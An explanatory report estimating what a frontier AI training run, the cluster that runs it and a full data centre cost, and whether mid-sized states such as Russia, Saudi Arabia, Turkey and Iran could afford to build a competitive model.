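# The cost of a frontier AI training run compared with the budgets of mid-sized states

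## What is being compared, and why the answer depends on definitions

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, able to write, program, interpret images and operate a computer, whose abilities are at or near the best reached so far. Producing one takes an enormous amount of computation on specialised chips, and a few companies in the United States and China have provided nearly all the money. The question here is whether a state outside those two countries could pay for a competitive model by itself. Estimates of the cost range from about a billion dollars to tens of billions a year, mostly because they count different things.

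The question matters for proposals to put frontier AI under international control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in one joint public-private project. A companion agreement would stop states without a certified regulatory regime from importing advanced chips. Part of the reasoning was that if costs kept rising, only the richest companies and states could afford frontier training. A state outside the project would have to pay the full cost itself. If Russia or Turkey could do that easily, the project would control much less than its founders hoped.

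Governments also have a more immediate reason to ask. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) treat this as proof that a producing state can withdraw access within days, even from allies. They think building a national substitute is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states.

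### Runs, chips and clusters

A training run is the computation that produces one model, from its first exposure to data through later fine-tuning. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage needs less computation and more human labour than pre-training, though a growing share of recent gains in ability comes from it. Developers also do many runs that the public never sees, such as small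 experiments and failed attempts. The run that produces a released model is called the "final run".

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run used about 5×10^26 FLOP. It produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Larger runs may exist, because Epoch AI lists no figure for most of the newest models. A round 10^27 FLOP, twice the Grok 4 total, is a usable stand-in for a leading run in 2026. It may well be too low, because training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

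The chips that do this work are called accelerators, and the best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 32,000 years to perform 10^27 FLOP. A hundred thousand of them would need just under four months, and longer in practice, since no real run keeps its chips at peak speed. Developers therefore build clusters of thousands of accelerators, joined by a fast network so that they can all work on one model at the same time.

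Most large developers use a mixture of chips, which makes a simple count misleading, so analysts convert the totals into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic, so two clusters with the same total can differ in how well they train a model.

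A cluster needs a building, cooling and a power supply, and at the largest sizes these become a major construction project of their own. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023.

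Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that world AI computing capacity was around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, from customs and production data, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. New supply is easy to control at the source because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge accelerators, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains.

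### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI make the strongest public models, and their ranking depends on the week and the test. In the first week of November, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 60 points on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

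Two more American companies, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), belong in the group because of their computing power. Epoch AI believes that these five had more of it than any other AI developer in 2025 and 2026. A company can belong to the group without owning its chips, as Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs from cloud companies. A state that rented chips would pay for the months it used them, while one that bought them would pay for everything up front.

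The leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, work with much less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most ambitious open-weight models, scored 46 on the index on which Google's model scored 60.

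Lawmakers have tried to define the frontier by the size of the training run, which is easier to check than a model's ability. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, applied that threshold to developers around the world. The two borderline cases, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, fell below it based on estimates of the computation they used.

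But a larger training run does not always produce a more capable model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, used 6.6×10^25 FLOP, which would put it below the Californian threshold. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much computation and scored slightly lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The margins of error overlap, so the safest conclusion is that the extra computation gave Grok 4 no visible lead. If a state pays for a run of 10^27 FLOP, how good the resulting model is will depend on how its researchers use that computation.

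### The four states

"Mid-sized state" is a loose label. Its nearest relative in the literature, "middle power", is no firmer: Schwab and colleagues note that scholars of international relations have never settled on a definition, and they fall back on a practical one, a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has influence over how others use the models. Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Iran are useful test cases because they combine money and access to chips in different ways. (The economic figures below are rough, at market exchange rates.)

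- Russia has an economy of something over $2 trillion, in the same range as Italy or Canada. By military spending it is not mid-sized at all, since only the United States and China spend more. Western governments have barred sales of advanced chips to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so its buyers depend on middlemen and on whatever China will sell.
- Saudi Arabia has an economy of somewhat over $1 trillion, a large sovereign wealth fund and no general sanctions against it. HUMAIN, its state AI company, has plans for more than $100 billion of investment and 2,200 megawatts of data centres, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The hardware is American, and it comes with American conditions.
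- Turkey, a NATO member with an economy of roughly $1.5 trillion, can buy Western chips commercially. The United States imposed sanctions on its arms-procurement agency in 2020 over a purchase of Russian air-defence missiles, but these never amounted to a general embargo.
- Iran has the smallest economy of the four, a few hundred billion dollars. The fall of its currency and the war of 2026 make any dollar figure shaky. American sanctions cover nearly all trade with the country, chips included.

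Asking what Russia and Iran could afford means setting aside, for now, that nobody may legally sell them the best hardware. The question is still worth asking because smugglers get chips past the bans. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. And if Russia and Iran could not afford a training run even with open access to chips, the bans matter less than they seem to.

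### Competitive with what?

A claim that a state could build a "frontier-competitive" model can mean at least three things.

Funding a frontier training run can mean matching today's best model once. People who talk about a national flagship project usually mean this. The date matters a great deal, because a project that begins in December 2026 has to assemble hardware and staff before its run can start, and by the time it finishes, the best model will be a different one. If the computation used in leading runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a run that matches them today will be a fifth of their size a year later.

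A more modest aim is to match the best model of a year ago. Woodward and Rogoyski think a determined state can always manage this, because better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. The benefit is less clear, since the state can already download a model about as good. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released for download in April, scored 151.6 on the Epoch index, against 150.0 for GPT-5 from the previous August. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. A government that trains its own equivalent is therefore paying mainly for control. It knows what went into the model, and it can make another if foreign developers stop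 publishing theirs.

The most demanding definition is keeping pace, which means staying close to the best models year after year. A state must then keep spending, and each round costs more than the last. Woodward and Rogoyski add that keeping pace requires the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how, which they do not think money alone can buy. They see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to keeping pace.

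Many national AI programmes aim lower than any of these. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimated that a middle-income country could train a "usable" language model on H100s for $8 million to $14 million. Such a model may serve a ministry or a school system well, but it does not show that the country could train a frontier model. News coverage of "sovereign" models often does not make clear which kind is meant.

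### Which bill?

"Cost" is just as slippery. Four different sums go by that name:

- One run. This charges the model only for the share of the hardware's useful life that the run takes up, plus electricity. For 10^27 FLOP it comes to about $1.4 billion.
- The cluster. Someone has to buy the machines before any run can start, and enough of them to finish 10^27 FLOP in 100 days cost about $10 billion.
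- A full site. A one-gigawatt data centre, complete with its buildings, power equipment and chips, costs about $38 billion. It can train several models and serve users as well.
- A year of development. A leading developer's computing for a year, at 2026 rates, costs $40–50 billion. The final run is a small part of this.

Which of these figures to use depends on the state's situation and aims. The price of one run is the right figure for a state that can rent a cluster for a few months, or that has other work for the chips afterwards. A state under sanctions can probably do neither on this scale, so the purchase price of the cluster is a better guide to what it would have to spend. For a state that wants to keep pace with the frontier, only the yearly figure makes sense.

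Whether Turkey can afford frontier AI training depends on what that training includes. Turkey spends between $25 billion and $30 billion a year on its armed forces. It could afford one attempt at matching today's best model on rented chips, which would cost about 5% of that. This assumes the first attempt works, which is optimistic for a new team. If Turkey had to buy the cluster, the same attempt would cost at least a third of the military budget. Turkey could not afford to keep pace with Google or OpenAI, because the computing alone would cost more each year than its entire military.

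## What one training run costs

The smallest of the four bills, $1.4 billion for one run of 10^27 FLOP, comes from a calculation with four inputs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same formula to price the models of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

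The part in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour. It includes utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Dividing the size of the run by this number gives the chip-hours.

An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it performs about 1.4×10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 700 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $1.4 billion. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 H100s running continuously.

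The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would reduce the cost of the same run to roughly $0.7 billion. The actual saving is usually less than half, because developers keep the steps most sensitive to rounding errors in 16 bits or more.

### How much the inputs matter

None of the inputs is certain, and the result moves in proportion to each of them. These are the costs of a 10^27 FLOP run on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, in billions of dollars:

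| Utilisation | $1.50 an hour | $2.00 an hour | $2.74 an hour | $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

A utilisation of 40% is good but achievable. BLOOM, an open language model trained in 2022 by an international group of researchers, reached 48%, according to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). But BLOOM ran on 384 chips, and keeping several hundred thousand busy is much harder. Denain and Wu assume only 15–35% for pre-training, partly because the Chinese companies used the H800, an export version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A new national team could easily end up in that range even with the H100.

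Reinforcement learning is less efficient still. The model has to write long answers, one small piece at a time, before they can be rewarded or penalised. The chip's arithmetic units sit idle while it fetches the model's weights from memory for each piece. Denain and Wu put utilisation at this stage at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which suggests they are unsure of the figure. If half of the 10^27 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would take about 1.8 billion chip-hours and cost $3.5 billion at the same $2 per chip-hour. The $1.4 billion figure therefore suits a run dominated by pre-training but is too low for one that relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

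The hourly price is easier to observe, and it has risen in 2026. The last two columns of the table use mid-October prices from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower price is an index of actual transactions at smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and the higher is the median advertised price. A month earlier, 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the price on the trading platform Ornn had risen from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month. A four-year-old chip would normally get cheaper, but the H100's price has risen because companies that cannot get enough of Nvidia's newer chips are renting old ones instead.

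Using newer chips would not avoid this cost. The B200, from the generation after the H100, had an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It is a little over twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation the run would cost about $2.9 billion.

The assumption of $2 an hour is probably still fair for large developers, since they own their chips or rent them on long contracts signed when prices were lower. A state renting chips now would pay more. At October's transaction price the run costs $1.9 billion, or about 7% of Turkey's yearly military spending instead of 5%. This assumes the market could supply the chips. The advertised prices came from 36 listings by 34 providers, and a buyer looking for 290,000 H100s at once would push the price up.

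### Three ways to price a finished run

The formula gives the cost of a hypothetical run. Cottier and colleagues produced the most thorough historical estimates for existing models, estimating costs in three ways. Their main sample was 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each trained in one of the ten largest runs at the time of its release.

Their preferred method charges a run for the value that the hardware loses while the run occupies it. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more computation per dollar. From the historical rate of that improvement, the researchers worked out that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. This gives a simple approximation:

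amortised cost ≈ value of a chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip loses value. The chip's value includes a share of the server and the network, and the researchers then add the cost of electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million, the two most expensive runs in the sample. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the training run.

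On average, the accelerators made up 44% of this cost, other server components 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. The cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs raises the growth rate to about threefold a year. Google does not sell these chips, so the researchers had to guess what they cost.

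A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by what a cloud company would have charged for them. Its cost estimates grow at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year (interval 2.1 to 3.1), but are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues attribute the difference to leading developers owning their hardware or negotiating private deals instead of paying public prices. A rental price also covers the building and the cloud company's profit, which the amortised figure excludes. The rental price is more realistic for a state unless it has other work for the chips after the run.

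The third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. It needs far more information, so the researchers applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They estimated that total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They estimated staff costs from the contributor lists in the developers' papers and typical pay at American technology companies, a median of $330,000 a year including shares and overheads.

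Staff accounted for 29–49% of the total for these four models, computing hardware for 47–64% and energy for only 2–6%. Much of the pay was in company shares, and without these, staff accounted for 19–33%. GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors, compared with 25 for GPT-3, and its hardware cost over its whole development was $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. Headline figures for cheap models, including the well-known low figure from China's DeepSeek, usually cover only the final run.

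Cottier and colleagues consider their amortised cost estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and five for TPUs. They could check only two models against independent figures. The developers of OPT-175B reported a run of 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the final run's share of the project's grant was about $1.2 million, between an amortised estimate of $0.8 million and a rental estimate of $2 million. The amortised estimates were too low in both cases, which is a reason to treat the $40 million for GPT-4 as nearer the bottom of the range than the middle.

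### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

The sample ends in 2023, so its costs are out of date. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4 and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027, which is a month away.

The best-documented large run since then is Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch reached that cost in two ways, by pricing the chip-hours at rental rates of about $2 an hour and by adding depreciation to the cost of power. The run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would have cost between $25 million and $62 million at the prices Epoch assumed. Epoch inferred the chip-hours from xAI's public statements, many of them vague, about how far the company had scaled up from Grok 3.

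If Grok 4 used 5×10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours, its average utilisation was 57% of the 16-bit peak. That would be remarkably high for any run, especially one with a great deal of reinforcement learning. xAI may have done part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the two estimates may be off. At the 40% utilisation used for the reference run, Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million.

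GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost nearly as much to train as Grok 4. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU per hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of $400 million to $500 million. Epoch based its estimate of the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

Other well-known models were much cheaper. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also from February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model (quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, 2025). Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

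| Model | Released | FLOP | Cost of the final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2×10^25 | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues, depreciation and energy |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | below 10^26 | a few tens of millions | Anthropic's statement to Mollick, quoted by Willison |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | more than GPT-5 | $400–500 million | Epoch AI's cluster size, duration and rental price |
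| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | $490 million | Epoch AI, two methods |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | about $90 million | formula at 40% and $2, probably too low |
| Leading models of 2026 | 2026 | about 10^27 | $0.9–1.9 billion | inferred from power and chips |

The last row is the least certain, because the developers have published neither the size nor the cost of these runs. Outside estimates start from electricity. A leading developer had perhaps one to two gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, for all purposes. If it gave 300 megawatts to one run, that would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either set has a peak of about 4×10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and would perform a little over 1.2×10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. This reasoning gives about 10^27 FLOP for models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Such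 a run would use about 430 million H100-hours and cost about $0.9 billion at $2 an hour. Doubling the share of power or the length of the run would double both the FLOP and the cost.

By published estimates, the forecast billion-dollar run has not yet happened. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds that the record rose roughly tenfold, after inflation, between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is a doubling every year, slower than the trend of 2.4-fold a year, and it puts the record at about the cost of Grok 4. The database has no cost for many of the newest models, so the true record is probably higher. If the estimates of 10^27 FLOP are right, the largest runs of 2026 cost about $1 billion or more, and the forecast was accurate almost to the year.

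Saudi Arabia, one of the four states, has already paid for a sizeable run through its state oil company, Aramco. Epoch AI lists Aramco's Metabrain model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP, though with low confidence. That is close to the compute used for a frontier model of its day, since Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of early 2024, used an estimated 1.6×10^25 FLOP, but the run did not make Aramco a frontier developer. By the formula, Metabrain's final run would have cost about $15 million, roughly a ninetieth of the cost of the reference run.

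### The forecasts of $10 billion and $100 billion models

Company executives expected costs to rise much faster than this. The most specific forecasts came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In mid-2024 he said that existing models cost about $100 million and that some then in training were "more like a billion". He expected models costing $10 billion or $100 billion to follow in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*. Later that year, Data Center Dynamics reported, he gave figures of roughly $1 billion at present, give or take a factor of three, a few billion in 2025 and more than $10 billion in 2026, with an ambition to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he again spoke of models costing up to $10 billion to train, "which now we're getting to".

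If these figures refer to single runs, only the estimate for 2024 is about right. The cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September of that year, is just within a factor of three of it. The largest known run of 2025 cost about half a billion dollars, compared with the estimate of a few billion. Outside estimates for 2026 are $1 billion to $2 billion, compared with $10 billion.

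The forecasts are much more accurate as predictions of total spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion. Amodei switched between the price of a model and the price of a cluster, sometimes within a single answer, and news reports generally did not distinguish the two. His $10 billion forecast for 2026 was closer to the price of a cluster than to the cost of a training run.

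Runs of that price may still come. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from $1.4 billion in 2026, they would pass $10 billion around the start of 2029 and $100 billion in 2031. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies the governance of computing power, warned in 2023 that by the mid-2030s the hardware for a single model could in theory cost more than the American economy produces in a year (Fortune, 2024). The arithmetic is sound, since the purchase price of training hardware grew 2.5-fold a year in the data of Cottier and colleagues, and $800 million growing at that rate passes $30 trillion in about 2034. Heim was arguing that the trend has to break before then, because "the capabilities need to be quite good" to justify even 1% of GDP.

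### Why runs stopped growing steadily

The trend has already become less regular. OpenAI used to give each new generation of GPT about 100 times as much training computation as the last. GPT-5 got only three or four times as much as GPT-4, and less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

One reason was that size alone had proved disappointing. GPT-4.5 was very large for its time, and many people found it underwhelming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI seemed to think GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

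Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much computation in pre-training as in post-training. Around September of that year, developers gained a cheaper way to improve models, using new reinforcement learning techniques that taught them to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), tripling post-training computation now improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training. Because post-training was about a hundredth of the total, tripling it added only about 2% to the computation a model needed. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training.

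OpenAI chose to do as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, although it could in principle have applied the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5. Scaling up reinforcement learning takes many experiments and a large supply of suitable tasks, which take longer to prepare for a bigger model, and competitors were close behind. OpenAI moved money from the final run into experiments. Its spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship run shrank.

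This way of saving money soon stops working, because once post-training is as large as pre-training, tripling it doubles the cost of the whole run. xAI reached that point early. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that it used ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that post-training could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year and that larger runs would then return. The estimates of 10^27 FLOP for 2026 fit that prediction but are too uncertain to confirm it.

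Developers have also been making runs bigger by making them longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, accounting for roughly a third of the growth in computation. Developers planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to start later, because a later run with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach this nine-month limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers can make runs bigger only by using more or faster chips.

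A state that is willing to wait can train with fewer chips. Extending a run of 10^27 FLOP from 100 days to nine months reduces the number of H100s needed from 290,000 to about 110,000. The chip-hours and the $1.4 billion cost stay the same, but the state has far fewer machines to buy before it can begin.

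## What the chips and buildings cost

To train on its own hardware, a state first has to buy the whole cluster. For the reference run, that means 290,000 H100s and their servers, a network, a building and a power connection, which together cost about $10 billion. This is seven times the cost of the run itself, because the run uses the machines for only a hundred days, a little over 5% of a five-year working life.

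The $10 billion figure is based on the cost of Meta's recent data centre in South Carolina. Epoch AI's *Meta Aiken* (2026) puts the site at 147,000 H100-equivalents and $4.9 billion, or about $33,000 per H100-equivalent, including its share of the rest of the data centre. At that rate, 290,000 H100-equivalents would cost just under $10 billion. Nobody would order H100s today. Aiken probably runs on Nvidia's newer B300, which counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the order would be for roughly 115,000 B300s, which would need about 250 megawatts.

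The purchase price depends on the same assumptions as the cost of the run. A team that reaches only 20% utilisation needs twice as many chips and pays about $19 billion. Using 8-bit numbers lowers the price by half at most. Extending the run to nine months lowers it to $3.6 billion but delays the model by nearly six months.

SpaceXAI has built two clusters in Memphis of almost exactly the reference size. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists 276,000 H100-equivalents at $12.9 billion, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 278,000 at $9.1 billion. Epoch AI estimates a site's cost from its electricity use, so Colossus 1 looks more expensive because some of its chips are older and use more electricity for the same work.

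### How Epoch AI prices a data centre

These costs are Epoch AI's estimates, not figures from company accounts. Epoch AI uses building permits, company statements and satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site's computing hardware can draw. It then multiplies that power by a fixed price of $38 billion per gigawatt, given in its *Methodology*. Of that, $26 billion is for servers and network, and $12 billion is for the building, land and power connections.

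The cost per gigawatt here refers to "IT power", the capacity of the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20–40% to that, so the cost per gigawatt of total site power is lower, typically $30 billion. A government that announces a one-gigawatt data centre may mean IT power or total site power. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), was higher, at $44 billion, because it was per gigawatt of server power, a still narrower measure. Epoch AI counts IT power as 1.14 times server power, so the earlier estimate is equivalent to almost $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

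ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* independently estimated a cost of $24 billion per gigawatt, compared with Epoch AI's $30 billion. It priced an American site with 400 megawatts of total power at $4 billion for construction and $5.6 billion for Nvidia racks. The estimate leaves out the network between racks, which probably explains some of the difference.

Epoch AI applies the same price per watt to every site, whatever chips it holds, on the grounds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. This is reasonable for a world total but gives only a rough estimate for any one site. Epoch AI's power estimates are also uncertain, and should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Both sources of error affect the $10 billion estimate for the reference cluster, so the actual cost could easily be $7 billion or $14 billion.

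### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

To compare a data centre with a yearly budget, or with rent, the up-front price has to become a yearly charge. Epoch AI does this with a standard formula:

yearly charge = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. The result is the level payment that would pay off a loan for the whole purchase, with interest, by the time the equipment is worn out. With Epoch AI's inputs, each dollar of servers and network costs 24 cents a year and each dollar of building 13 cents, because buildings last longer. For one gigawatt this gives roughly:

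| | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $26 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Building, land, power connections | $12 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, water | – | the small remainder |
| Total | $38 billion | about $8.5 billion |

The total matches Epoch AI's published figure of $8.5 million a year per megawatt. Servers and networking make up nearly three-quarters of it. An earlier version, based on H100 servers and a smaller site, gave $10.8 million.

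Electricity accounts for only about 7% of the cost, at an American industrial price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and average use of 71% of capacity. Cheap energy would therefore help Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran very little, since even free electricity would save them less than a tenth of the cost. Getting electricity to the site is a separate problem that takes time to solve even with more money.

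How long the chips last matters much more. Epoch AI finds that the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. At an illustrative 9% cost of capital, the yearly charge on the hardware is 40% of its price over three years and 20% over seven. For $26 billion of hardware, that is $10.3 billion or $5.2 billion a year, while all other costs stay at a little over $2 billion.

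The right useful life to assume for the chips depends on what the state wants. ChinaTalk assumed three years, but conceded that chips can run much longer and that three years may just be when replacing them makes financial sense. The high rents for four-year-old H100s in 2026 support a longer life. A state that wants to keep pace with the frontier should still plan on about three years, because its competitors will be training on better chips by then. A state that cannot get replacements will run its chips until they break, and its yearly cost will look low because the purchase price is spread over more years.

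Epoch AI's calculation uses the cost of capital for American computer-services companies. Some of the four states would pay more to borrow dollars. With a cost of capital of 15% instead of 9% and the same chip life, the hardware for a gigawatt would cost about $1 billion more a year.

At $8.5 million per megawatt, the 250-megawatt reference cluster costs about $2.2 billion a year. A hundred-day run therefore costs the owner $0.6 billion, less than half the $1.4 billion it would cost to rent. But owning is cheaper only if the cluster stays busy for the rest of its life. A state that trains one model and then leaves the machines idle has paid $10 billion for that model, minus whatever it gets from reselling the chips.

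### The largest sites

The biggest American sites are several times the size of the reference cluster. These are Epoch AI's newest figures:

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | about $47 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |
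| Aiken, South Carolina | Meta | 129 MW | 147,000 | $4.9 billion |

The cost given for Colossus 2 is its power in Epoch AI's latest ranking multiplied by $38 billion per gigawatt. The last itemised entry, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), lists 946 megawatts and a cost of $35.8 billion in August. New Carlisle has also grown. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) lists its cost as $34.5 billion before two more buildings came into use in October.

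New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Abilene's Nvidia chips. By Epoch AI's method, an H100-equivalent costs $48,000 at New Carlisle and $31,000 at Abilene. Amazon may well pay less than $48,000, since it designs the chip itself and avoids Nvidia's margin. The method doesn't capture any such saving because it uses the same price per watt for both sites.

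Companies' announcements can be a poor guide to these costs. In 2024 Meta presented Aiken as an investment of more than $800 million, a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate, presumably because the announcement did not include the chips. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that only about a quarter of the power planned for data centres above 100 megawatts will come into use, because developers will build only half of the proposed sites and only half of those will reach their planned power. The 2,200 megawatts that Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has planned would cost $66 billion to $84 billion at Epoch AI's prices, depending on which kind of megawatt HUMAIN means. If a quarter of that came into use, it would be 550 megawatts, still twice the power of the reference cluster.

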